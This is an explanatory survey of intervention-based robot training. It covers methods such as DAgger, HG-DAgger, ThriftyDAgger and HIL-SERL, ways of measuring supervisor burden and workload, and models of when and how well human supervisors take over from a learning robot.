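# Supervisor fatigue and the allocation of human attention in training by intervention

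## What is intervention-based training, and why does it depend on human attention?

Intervention-based training teaches a robot, or any other agent that acts in steps, through human correction. A person watches the agent attempt a task, takes control when something goes wrong, and hands control back when the problem is resolved. Software then uses the recorded correction to improve the agent's behaviour. Research laboratories train robot arms and self-driving cars this way. Commercial robot operators keep remote staff who can step in when a robot is stuck; Waymo calls this "fleet response" and Zoox calls it "TeleGuidance", according to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023).

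*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a training session of this kind. A robot arm with seven joints has to fit a peg into a hole of matching shape, with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, using only camera images. A person watches with one hand on a 3D mouse, a knob that moves the arm in whatever direction the person pushes or twists it. Suppose the peg catches on the rim and jams. The person pushes the knob, which overrides the arm's controller, and frees the peg. After a few steps the person lets go and the arm continues on its own. The computer stores the camera images and movements from the whole attempt, then retrains the controller on everything collected so far before the next attempt begins.

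The *state* is the situation at one moment, which the robot observes through its sensors. For a robot arm, these observations are typically a camera image and readings of the arm's own position. An *action* is the command for the next moment, such as a small movement of the gripper. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to actions. The *supervisor* is the person who watches the robot and can take control. An *intervention*, or takeover, is a period when the supervisor controls the robot in place of the policy.

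Engineers have two main ways of producing a policy. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and the policy learns to reproduce the person's actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict what the demonstrator did next from a given image. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a reward that is almost as simple as possible in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, giving a 1 when an image classifier judges the task complete and a 0 otherwise. Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the feedback in both approaches typically comes from a human expert. When a person takes over from the policy, the resulting data can be used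 in either approach.

### Why demonstrations are not enough

Someone has to watch the robot because recordings of a person inserting the peg fifty times would not prepare it for its own mistakes. Ordinary statistical learning assumes that the cases a model meets in use come from the same source as the cases it learned from. A robot's actions help determine what it sees next, so its first slip breaks that assumption. A skilled demonstrator never leaves the peg tilted against the rim, so the recordings don't show what to do when the robot does.

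Slips are hard to avoid. Santana lists causes including too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, motor delays, and demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot. Each slip takes the robot a little further into unfamiliar states, where the policy is less accurate and slips again. Researchers call the mismatch between demonstrated and visited states *covariate shift*, and the resulting buildup of slips *compounding error*.

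*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a policy's errors can compound. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. The square comes from the worst case, in which the robot never recovers from its first slip and every later step is also wrong. A slip at step one then leads to T mistakes, and a slip at step two leads to T − 1. The first slip has a probability of at most ε of falling on any given step, so the expected total is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about five mistakes per attempt, compared with 0.1 if each slip were isolated.

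Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts like behaviour cloning, with a first policy trained on a recording of the expert performing the task. That policy then runs the robot while the computer logs every state it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action he or she would have taken there. These labelled states are added to the earlier data, a new policy is trained on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. Over the rounds, the collection comes to include the situations that the robot's own errors produce. In early rounds, when the policy is still poor, the robot can take the expert's action instead of the policy's with a set probability at each step.

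DAgger guarantees that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error in states that the learned policies visit and u is the damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, the length of the task. When a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. For example, the expert can recover from a peg resting askew on the rim but not from a bent contact pin, which labelling the correct action afterwards does not repair.

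Later theory has complicated the case for keeping an expert available during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning from recordings alone can also reduce the growth in error from quadratic to linear when trained with the logarithmic loss. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state and that the class of policies includes the expert's. Under those conditions, querying the expert during training brings no further gain without stronger assumptions about the policies.

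Learning only from expert recordings is less reliable, though, for robots that move smoothly through space. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic policy trained this way can do exponentially worse in execution than in training as the task gets longer, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Spreading the demonstrations widely enough can avoid this, as can using a less simple policy, such as one that commits to short sequences of actions. This result is more relevant here than the first, because a peg and an arm move through continuous positions. Foster and colleagues also expect that interaction with the expert probably helps in practice, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding error.

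### From labelling to taking over

In DAgger's original form, the learner does most of the driving, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action. This is easy for a planning program but unnatural for a person, because people steer by feeling what their commands do. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that if the person's commands have no effect, or only some of them do, the person experiences something like a lag in the controls and starts to overcorrect, which makes the labels worse. They instead let the person take full control whenever he or she sees fit and keep it until handing it back.

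Most current systems work much like the one in the peg session. Training often begins with a few ordinary demonstrations, 20 per task in *ReF-HIL* (2026), and continues with live corrections through a SpaceMouse, a commercial 3D mouse. In *PAKT* (2026), the supervisor holds down a button to pause the policy, then moves the arm with a 3D mouse or pushes it by hand. When control transfers, the controller resets its target to the arm's actual position to reduce the jolt. When the supervisor lets go, the recorded correction goes into two stores, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's trial and error. The 2024 system from Luo and colleagues also saves corrections in both stores, but it saves the policy's own steps only in the second.

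### What a takeover is good for

One takeover can prevent harm, supply a correct action and signal that something was wrong. It often does all three, but not always. In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The braking prevents the crash, and it is an excellent signal that whatever the car was doing just beforehand was a mistake. But it is a poor action to imitate, because a car that learned from it would brake hard and late when it should have stayed out of that position altogether.

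Training methods differ in whether they rely on the supervisor's corrective actions or on the signal that the supervisor intervened. HG-DAgger and similar methods copy the corrective actions, so they need a supervisor who performs the task well. This is difficult with a complicated machine, and *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, treats takeover recordings as a mixture of good and bad from the outset. RLIF uses the signal, on the reasoning that spotting a mistake is easier than correcting it well. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then applies reinforcement learning so that the policy learns to avoid whatever makes people intervene.

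Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that a supervisor who leaves the robot alone is also judging its behaviour, and they use those stretches for training too. But this works only if the supervisor was watching. Under RLIF's scoring, a step gets a 0 whether the supervisor watched and accepted it or was checking a phone. If the peg jams while the supervisor is looking away, the jam enters the data as acceptable behaviour. If the supervisor takes over late, the −1 goes to a later step than the one that caused the problem. Inattention can therefore mislabel data as well as leave gaps in it.

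Luo and colleagues' *RLIF* makes this dependence explicit with a simulated supervisor, which compares its preferred action with the robot's. If its own action is better by more than a margin δ, it intervenes with probability β (they suggest a value such as 0.95). Otherwise it intervenes with probability 1 − β. When β is high, takeovers closely track the robot's errors, but at 0.5 they would carry no information about those errors. The model keeps β constant, so the simulated supervisor stays equally alert throughout the session.

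### Who decides when

In a *human-gated* scheme, the supervisor watches continuously and decides when to intervene, while in a *robot-gated* scheme, the robot decides when to request an intervention. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) and *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, both make this distinction. In either scheme, the person supplies the correction.

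In a human-gated scheme, the supervisor must watch the robot continuously, even though it is doing fine most of the time. The supervisor must also judge when the robot needs help and when it can resume control, and Hoque and colleagues consider both judgements unintuitive and unreliable. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method does not suit settings where the person cannot quickly recognise a dangerous situation and react to it.

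A robot-gated scheme lets the supervisor do something else until the robot requests help. ThriftyDAgger, for example, requests help when a state looks unfamiliar or when the policy seems likely to fail. These requests interrupt the supervisor's other work. Every change of control between robot and supervisor is a *context switch*, and each one brings a delay while the person finds the right screen, works out what has happened and takes the controls. The robot must also request help early enough to prevent the failure, but rarely enough for the scheme to be worthwhile. If it fails to request help when it should, there may be nobody watching to notice. With several robots per person, a robot-gated scheme becomes hard to avoid because, according to Robohub, people cannot effectively monitor many robots at once and are prone to fatigue.

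In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent does even more of the supervisor's job, choosing when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to return control. A human can take over as a safety backstop, so presumably someone still has to be there.

### What the work demands of the supervisor

The supervisor's work consists of watching, noticing, switching, controlling, resetting and labelling. These tasks tire a person in different ways, and a method that reduces one may increase another.

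Watching means paying attention to the robot while nothing happens. Noticing means seeing that the robot's current course will lead to a problem, such as a jam. An operator can fail to notice this while looking straight at the arm. A *missed intervention* is a moment when the operator should have taken over but did not. Many current policies make noticing harder because they output a short sequence of movements at a time. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) observes that the robot may have carried out part of a bad movement before the operator can see where it leads.

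Switching is the change of control, including the reorientation it requires. Controlling means steering a machine with many joints through a small device, often with less dexterity than the operator's own hands would have. The supervisor also has to judge how much help to give and when to stop. For their 2024 system, Luo and colleagues advise the operator to give specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Habitually taking over for long stretches and carrying the task all the way to success leads the learning algorithm to overestimate the robot's chances of success, especially early in training.

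Resetting means putting the scene back so that another attempt can start. Sometimes a scripted motion can do this, but often a person has to, for instance by laying a loose USB cable back on the table. A *hard reset* is a physical restoration of a failed robot or its scene that only a person can perform. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), the operator can also send an emergency signal when a state is dangerous or no correction can resolve it. The signal marks the attempt as a failure and forces a reset.

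Finally, labelling covers the labels a person provides in addition to any steering. In DAgger, the person gives the correct action for each state. In HiL-ResRL, the person judges success or failure, and the system treats that judgement as the ground truth for when an attempt is over. Luo and colleagues' 2024 system moves much of this work to before training, when someone operates the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The image classifier learns from these examples to give the reward. If it still makes mistakes, a person may have to collect more.

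## How is a supervisor's effort measured?

Researchers measure a supervisor's effort with formulas, questionnaires, second tasks and body sensors, and each method covers only part of the work. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues define *supervisor burden* as the time that interventions cost the supervisor during one attempt at the task:

B = C(L + I)

C is the average number of times per attempt that control passes from the robot to the supervisor. L is the delay that each intervention adds through the handovers to the supervisor and back. I is the average number of actions the supervisor performs per intervention. The unit is the timestep, the time one action takes. A supervisor who takes over twice, each time losing 6 timesteps to the handovers and steering for 10, has a burden of 2 × (6 + 10), or 32 timesteps.

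The delay matters because many short interventions can take more of a supervisor's time than a few long ones. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a supervisor who performs 20 actions in total. In this earlier version of the formula, L is the delay of a single switch, and every takeover involves two switches. Ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20 steps, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If a switch takes 5 steps, the totals are 120 and 40 steps.

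### Why the switching delay can reverse a ranking

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, while a person intervened through a keyboard. Their baselines included SafeDAgger, which hands over control when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. During training, SafeDAgger needed an average of 3.89 interventions and 19.8 human actions per attempt, or about five actions per intervention. ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 actions, or about fifty per intervention.

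The burden is therefore 3.89L + 19.8 for SafeDAgger and 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger. The two are equal at a delay L of about 8 steps. With a delay of 2 steps, the burden is 28 steps for SafeDAgger and 45 for ThriftyDAgger. With a delay of 20 steps, it is 98 for SafeDAgger and 61 for ThriftyDAgger.

Hoque and colleagues also ran a user study with a similar simulated task, in which participants using the robot-gated methods spent about two seconds on each action. At that pace, the crossover at eight steps comes after roughly 16 seconds. A person who only has to change windows might regain control faster than that, but a person who has to walk over to a real robot might take longer.

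These averages cover only successful attempts. Hoque and colleagues excluded failures because attempts that reach the 175-step limit would distort the counts, but the supervisor works during failed attempts too. Over the whole training run of 10,000 steps, excluding the initial demonstrations, SafeDAgger took 334 interventions and 1,540 human actions, while ThriftyDAgger took 84 interventions and 4,153 human actions. With these totals, the crossover rises to about 10.5 steps. The SafeDAgger run produced only 48 completed tasks, compared with 76 for ThriftyDAgger. Dividing each method's totals by its completed tasks lowers the crossover to about 4 steps.

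In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues report a crossover of this kind, which they call the *cutoff latency*. LazyDAgger modifies SafeDAgger so that the supervisor keeps control for longer, and it burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger does when a switch takes longer than the cutoff. The cutoff was 0, 4.3 and 7.6 steps per switch in three simulated locomotion tasks, in which a trained program played the supervisor. It was 0.28 steps on a real robot that smoothed and folded fabric. Each action in the fabric task was a whole pick-and-pull movement, so almost any real switch would take longer than the cutoff. Reporting the cutoff lets readers apply the result to their own switching delay.

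The burden formula also treats every step of control as equally hard. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a mathematical model of delegation, separates how long a person is in control from how hard they work during that time. In one comparison, the person works harder while in control, but for so much less time that total effort falls. A count of steps would reflect only the drop in time.

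### Return on human effort

Burden measures what supervision costs but not what it achieves. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger later threaded the ring unaided in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger, and B takes no account of the difference. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure that does. It applies to a *fleet*, a set of robots that run the same policy at the same time in separate workspaces. *Return on human effort*, or ROHE, is the expected value of this ratio:

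ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. Total reward is the sum over all robots for the whole period, and in the experiments each completed task earned a reward of 1. Total human time, which Hoque and colleagues count in hundreds of timesteps, is the time people spend helping robots by steering them or performing hard resets. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when nobody helps.

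Suppose two people oversee 20 robots that complete 300 tasks. If the robots receive 400 steps of help, total human time is 4, measured in hundreds of steps, and the return on human effort (ROHE) is (2/20) × 300/(1 + 4), or 6. If they receive 900 steps of help for the same 300 tasks, ROHE drops to 3.

A fleet that completes only 30 tasks with no help also scores 3, because (2/20) × 30/1 = 3. Hoque and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation of robot hands turning a cube. Early in the run, a rule that sent help only to robots whose policy was uncertain had a much higher ROHE than the alternatives, despite completing very few tasks. They attribute this to the extremely small amount of human time it used. ROHE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of completed tasks.

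Because of the scaling by M, adding idle supervisors also raises ROHE. If the operator of the 20 robots hires two more people who never receive a request, the tasks and the human time stay the same, but M doubles. ROHE rises from 6 to 12, although the wage bill has doubled too. ROHE also omits the switching delay, because Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors have perfect situational awareness and can move between robots instantly.

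### Time spent watching

Both measures start counting when a robot gets help. A person who watches a robot for an hour without touching the controls has a burden of zero and adds nothing to the human time in ROHE.

In the *ThriftyDAgger* user study, ten participants oversaw three simulated robots under four methods. With the three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, which is human-gated, they had to watch all three robots continuously and could not play.

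| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Seconds of active control | Card pairs found | Rated mental demand and frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 533 | no game | higher |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 448 | 17.7 | higher |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 415 | 20.9 | lower |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 365 | 33.0 | lower |

According to the burden formula, HG-DAgger is less work than LazyDAgger at any switching delay below about 36 steps, but participants rated it as more demanding and more frustrating. An HG-DAgger session lasted 793 seconds on average, and participants had to pay attention throughout. They spent about 260 of those seconds, a third of the session, watching without steering. The sessions were longer partly because the computer needed more time to draw all three robots at once.

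*Takeover rate*, the share of time or attempts in which a person intervenes, doesn't measure the effort of watching without intervening. In *Mulligan* (2026), a method for collecting training data on a working robot, the share of video frames under human control generally fell from one training round to the next, but an operator still supervised all 1,009 collection attempts. Takeover rate can also mislead when methods differ in how hard they make the robot's task. *Mulligan* directs practice towards situations where the policy performs poorly, so having the same takeover rate as another method does not necessarily mean that its policy is equally good. Dividing the takeover rate by the policy's failure rate is one way to adjust for this, but the result also depends on how long each takeover lasts.

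Takeover counts also depend on the supervisor. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in earlier than more experienced operators, so changing the staff could change the takeover rate even if the robot stays the same.

Some researchers count *expert actions*, the number of commands or labels that a person supplies. This count is easy to log and works reasonably well for comparing sets of demonstrations. It works less well for comparing demonstrations with takeovers, because interventions took more effort than demonstrations, relative to the shortest possible solution, for all eight participants in *Q-OIL* (2026).

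### Asking supervisors about their workload

Logs of takeovers don't record mental effort, so many researchers ask participants about it. The most common instrument in research on remotely controlled robots is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, according to *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024). Sandra Hart developed the questionnaire at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Respondents rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also judge how much each factor contributes to their workload, and the researcher weights the ratings accordingly.

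Robotics researchers have altered the questionnaire so much that scores from different studies are rarely comparable. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019) adds up six ratings, each on a 21-point scale, for totals of 53.9 for a search task and 76.9 for stacking a tower. *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024) drops the weighting and uses a scale from 0 to 10. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) drops the question on time pressure and uses a scale from 1 to 7. For *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues kept only mental demand and frustration, on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked about all four methods at the end of the experiment, so participants had to rate the earlier ones from memory.

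Even a consistent version of NASA-TLX can miss the burden of staying alert. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared three ways of teaching a household robot about a person's belongings. In the first, the person had to work out what the robot still needed to know. In the second and third, the robot asked questions, either after the task or during it. Average NASA-TLX scores were almost identical, at 3.13, 3.01 and 3.09. But participants also rated how much they had to keep checking for missing information and worry about leaving something out. Those ratings averaged 4.67 when the person was responsible, compared with 2.87 when the robot asked after the task and 2.72 when it asked during the task.

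This kind of monitoring differs from watching an arm for signs of trouble, but the same participants answered both sets of questions, so the result is still good evidence that a general workload score can miss a specific burden. *BlenDAgger* (2026), which compared two ways of giving corrections with 14 non-experts, also added questions to the weighted NASA-TLX, including whether participants knew when the robot needed correcting. Most studies of human-gated training could easily add questions about vigilance.

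### Second tasks and physiological measures

Performance on a second task is a less subjective measure. If supervising robots uses up attention, people should do worse at whatever else they are doing. Participants in the *ThriftyDAgger* study rated LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger as about equally demanding, but they found 21 pairs of cards with LazyDAgger and 33 with ThriftyDAgger in the card game they played while supervising. The game couldn't measure the burden of HG-DAgger because nobody could watch three robots and play at the same time.

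People can also maintain their performance on the second task while doing worse on the first. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compared a joystick with a system that uses the operator's gaze to help direct a robot arm, while participants also monitored for signals. Accuracy and response time on the monitoring task were practically the same with both controls. But with gaze assistance, monitoring slowed participants less on the arm task on average, and NASA-TLX scores were lower. If the researchers had scored only the monitoring task, they would have concluded that the two controls were equally demanding.

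Physiological measures don't require the person to stop and answer questions or do extra work. Pupils widen as mental load increases, but they also respond to light. *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023) used a formula to remove the light response from recordings of 41 people controlling a robot remotely, then added up how far each person's pupils widened beyond their baseline during the task. Movement also affects pupil size, since more complex movements can widen the pupils while more precise ones narrow them. When a supervisor switches between watching and fine steering, both the mental load and the movement change.

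Other sensors record heart rate, skin conductance, or brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). *On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* (2020) recorded all of these from ten people learning to operate a simulated space robot, though its detailed analysis covers only the EEG. It normalised most measures for each person, which suits finding changes within one person but is less useful for comparing supervisors.

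Physiological and questionnaire measures need not agree. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) studied people working beside a robot that either adapted to them or did not. With the adaptive robot, participants had smaller pupils and reported less mental load. Yet once the researchers accounted for the experimental conditions, a person's score on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire did not significantly predict pupil size. The two measures agreed about the robots but were not interchangeable for measuring one person's workload. Participants were working with the robot, not teaching it, so the relationship could differ for someone correcting a learning robot. *GAZELOAD* (2026) comes closer to that setting, with eye-tracking data from people who alternate between watching industrial robots and correcting their faults.

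### Control, learning and assurance effort

All these instruments measure effort during a session, but some of a supervisor's work happens before or after it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that improve through their own experience, proposes reporting three kinds of effort separately. *Control effort* goes into operating the robot, as in a takeover. *Learning effort* goes into demonstrations, corrections and labels for the outcomes of attempts. *Assurance effort* goes into audits, calibration, approvals of changes and maintenance of the software that checks the robot's work.

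Takeover time can fall while total oversight time rises. In its first week, a robot might need 60 minutes of takeovers and 10 minutes of labelling. By the tenth week, it might need only 12 minutes of takeovers, but people might spend 50 minutes labelling attempts and 40 minutes auditing an automatic success detector. Takeover time would have fallen by 80 per cent, while the total would have risen from 70 minutes to 102. The extra work may be worthwhile, but a graph of takeovers alone would make the robot look much more independent than it is.

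The categories need rules for overlapping work. One takeover can both prevent harm and supply training data, so the same minutes could count as control effort, learning effort or both. For this reason, Luo and colleagues recommend recording the different roles of an intervention separately. The rules also need to cover watching without acting, which could count as control effort because the person is ready to take over, or as assurance effort because the person is checking the robot's behaviour.

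Published counts often leave out much of the human work. Luo and colleagues cite a robot-training method called FIERCE, whose developers report 300 practice attempts per condition on each real task. That figure explicitly excludes setup, calibration, evaluation, resets and interventions. It is a valid count of practice attempts, but it doesn't measure how much human work the method needs.

Another option is to fix the result and measure the effort needed to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two software agents whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one agent's work but only 29.6 per cent of the other's. The same approach would suit robots because it avoids a problem with ROHE, under which a fleet can score well by doing very little with almost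 no help.

### What a complete report would contain

A complete report of supervisory effort would combine several of these measures and include enough detail for readers to recalculate the totals:

- **Attended time:** The hours each person spent steering, switching, resetting, labelling and watching. Time on standby belongs on a separate line, with a note on whether the person could do other work.
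- **Interventions:** The number and length of takeovers and the delay of each handover in seconds, for failed attempts as well as successful ones.
- **Control records:** Who was in control at each moment, what the policy proposed, what the robot actually did, and why the attempt ended. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends records of this kind because a human rescue can otherwise pass for a success by the policy.
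- **Quality of oversight:** How many problems the supervisor detected, how well he or she intervened, and whether the robot recovered. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists these alongside time and cognitive load.
- **Workload:** The exact questionnaire and when participants answered it, with separate questions about vigilance. If there was a second task, the report should give performance on both tasks.
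- **Work outside the session:** Demonstrations, labels, calibration, audits, failed training runs and the checks that people repeat after each update.
- **Results and staffing:** The number of completed tasks, the policy's success rate with and without help, and the number and experience of the supervisors.

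## When and how do people intervene if the choice is theirs?

In a human-gated scheme, one person's judgement determines which moments produce training data. Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger, an early and simple example, on a driving task in which a car weaved between stationary cars on a two-lane road.

### HG-DAgger step by step

Training starts with demonstrations. In the driving task, the person supplied 10,000 actions, and behaviour cloning turned them into a first policy. The policy then drives while the person watches. If the person considers the situation unsafe, he or she turns the steering wheel, which takes all control away from the policy. The person steers back to safety and presses a button to return control.

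The computer adds observations and actions to the training set only while the person is driving. After each round of several drives, it retrains the policy on everything collected so far, as in DAgger. Kelly and colleagues ran five rounds, each intended to add 2,000 human actions. The last round added fewer because the policy had learned to avoid dangerous situations.

The policy consists of several neural networks, and the computer also logs how much they disagree whenever the person takes over. Kelly and colleagues averaged this disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers to get a danger threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about a twelfth as often per metre when it started with disagreement below the threshold as when it started above it. The timing of the takeovers therefore contained information about danger.

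HG-DAgger models the supervisor as intervening whenever the current situation falls outside a fixed set of safe ones. In this model, the decision does not depend on how long the car has been in trouble or how often it has recovered from similar trouble before. The real-car tests also needed a second person, a safety driver, to monitor the vehicle throughout while the first person taught.

### Learning from corrections without copying them

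HIL-SERL, the 2024 system from Luo and colleagues, hands over control in the same way but uses the recordings differently. It uses reinforcement learning to find actions that lead to success, and the person's actions are some of the candidates rather than examples to copy. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from experience gathered during training. Human actions therefore carry a lot of weight early on, but the policy can abandon them when it finds better ones.

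Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on ten assembly and handling tasks, giving each the same number of attempts and a similar number of interventions. HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on every task, while HG-DAgger's succeeded in 54 per cent on average. Training took one to two and a half hours for most tasks, but six hours for fitting a timing belt. Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the system inserted a memory card in 48 per cent of attempts and never assembled a car dashboard.

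The share of time under human control fell to zero during HIL-SERL training but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger. Part of the HIL-SERL decline was deliberate, since the operators intervened often at first and gradually held back as the policy improved. Still, the perfect test scores confirm that the policies no longer needed help.

Some movements leave a supervisor no useful opportunity to take over. Luo and colleagues considered live correction impractical for one of their tasks, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, so they gave the system 30 demonstrations instead.

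Later systems apply similar methods to vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two of them: ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer the policy away from unsatisfactory motions. The handover itself can still cause problems, and *ROVE* cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover made the hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards.

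### What prompts a takeover

*Q-OIL* tests some common assumptions about supervisors against recordings of real ones. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 timesteps in the 24 training runs.

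To judge what was happening at each step, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task. They also trained a *value function*, which estimates how close a situation is to success. The value is high when the arm is about to grasp the object and lower when the arm has just knocked it away. The same method can score a single action by estimating how well things would go after it.

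Before people took over, the estimated value had typically stopped rising or begun to fall over several steps. This was true for every participant and task. The robot's actions scored almost the same at takeovers as at other moments, which suggests that people were not reacting to individual bad actions.

This finding may not show how people reason, for two reasons. First, people take time to react, so someone responding to one bad action might take over several steps later, when the current action looks normal but recent progress looks poor. Second, the paper describes participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions given to participants used similar words, that would have encouraged the behaviour the study found.

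### Modelling the decision

Researchers often test training methods with simulated supervisors, so they need a rule for when these should intervene. *Q-OIL* proposes one based on recent progress:

P(intervene) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the estimated value of the situation, k is the number of steps to look back, and δ is the threshold for poor progress. When progress falls below the threshold, the simulated supervisor intervenes with probability α. Otherwise it intervenes with probability β, which allows for takeovers that the rule does not explain.

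Korkmaz and Bıyık use a different rule in *MILE*, based on the robot's next action. Their supervisor compares the action he or she would take with what the robot seems likely to do:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

The constant c represents the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, making this a *probit* model. If the person's action is worth 2 units more than the robot's and c is 1, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. If intervening is harder and c is 3, it drops to Φ(−1), or about 16 per cent. People are also more likely to intervene when the stakes are higher. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, and a person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

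The two rules differ when small errors accumulate. Suppose an arm drifts slowly away from the object it should pick up. Each movement is only slightly worse than the best one, so the probit model gives a low probability of intervention at every step. The progress model adds up the lost progress, and the total eventually crosses its threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their probit model uses only the current state and so doesn't capture, for example, a person waiting to see whether the robot will recover.

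*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also treats the decision to intervene as dependent on the robot's earlier movements. It objects that *MILE* did not check whether its model reflects how people decide. Korkmaz and Bıyık found, with ten participants, that the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers or a rule that always predicted no takeover. But a model can predict a decision reasonably well without describing how the person made it.

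The progress model predicts interventions only roughly. On recordings held back from fitting, it identified 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the current action. But only 17.5 per cent of the moments it flagged were real interventions, compared with 11 per cent for the other rule. The best-fitting settings were a window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, a robot that stands still does not cross it, so the fitted rule describes people reacting more to lost progress than to a stall.

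### How good the corrections are

The participants' corrections were often poor. *Q-OIL* divides the estimated time to finish the task after a person's action by the estimated time after the best available action. The ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for interventions, where 1 is ideal. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control.

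The human action still had a higher estimated value than the robot's more often than not, in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections depending on the participant. For the participant with the lowest rate, nearly half of the corrections were no better than what the robot was about to do.

Some of these corrections may have been reasonable steps in a different plan. For example, a person might guide the gripper to the left side of an object when the policy is learning to grasp it from the right. The person cannot see the policy's plan, and either approach could work. The value estimates may also be higher for the approach the reference policy happened to learn, which would make the human actions look worse than they were.

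The main patterns held for all eight participants, which casts doubt on the assumption that supervisors react only to the current action and correct it almost perfectly. But eight people are too few to establish how often supervisors in general make poor corrections. The participants also had experience with remote control, and the robot and the target started in the same positions on every attempt, so novices supervising a real robot in a changing workplace could behave quite differently.

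### The robot's record and the supervisor's experience

A supervisor's standards can change with the robot's performance. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people watched a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes and could push the arm whenever they wanted. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in either 25 or 75 per cent of its 64 attempts. Participants more often withheld necessary corrections from the worse robot and gave unnecessary ones to the better robot. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes.

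Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a fixed script. The experiment therefore compared good and bad robots and did not show how one person responds as a robot improves. If the same tendency appears during training, people will miss errors early on, when there are many to correct, and interrupt good behaviour later.

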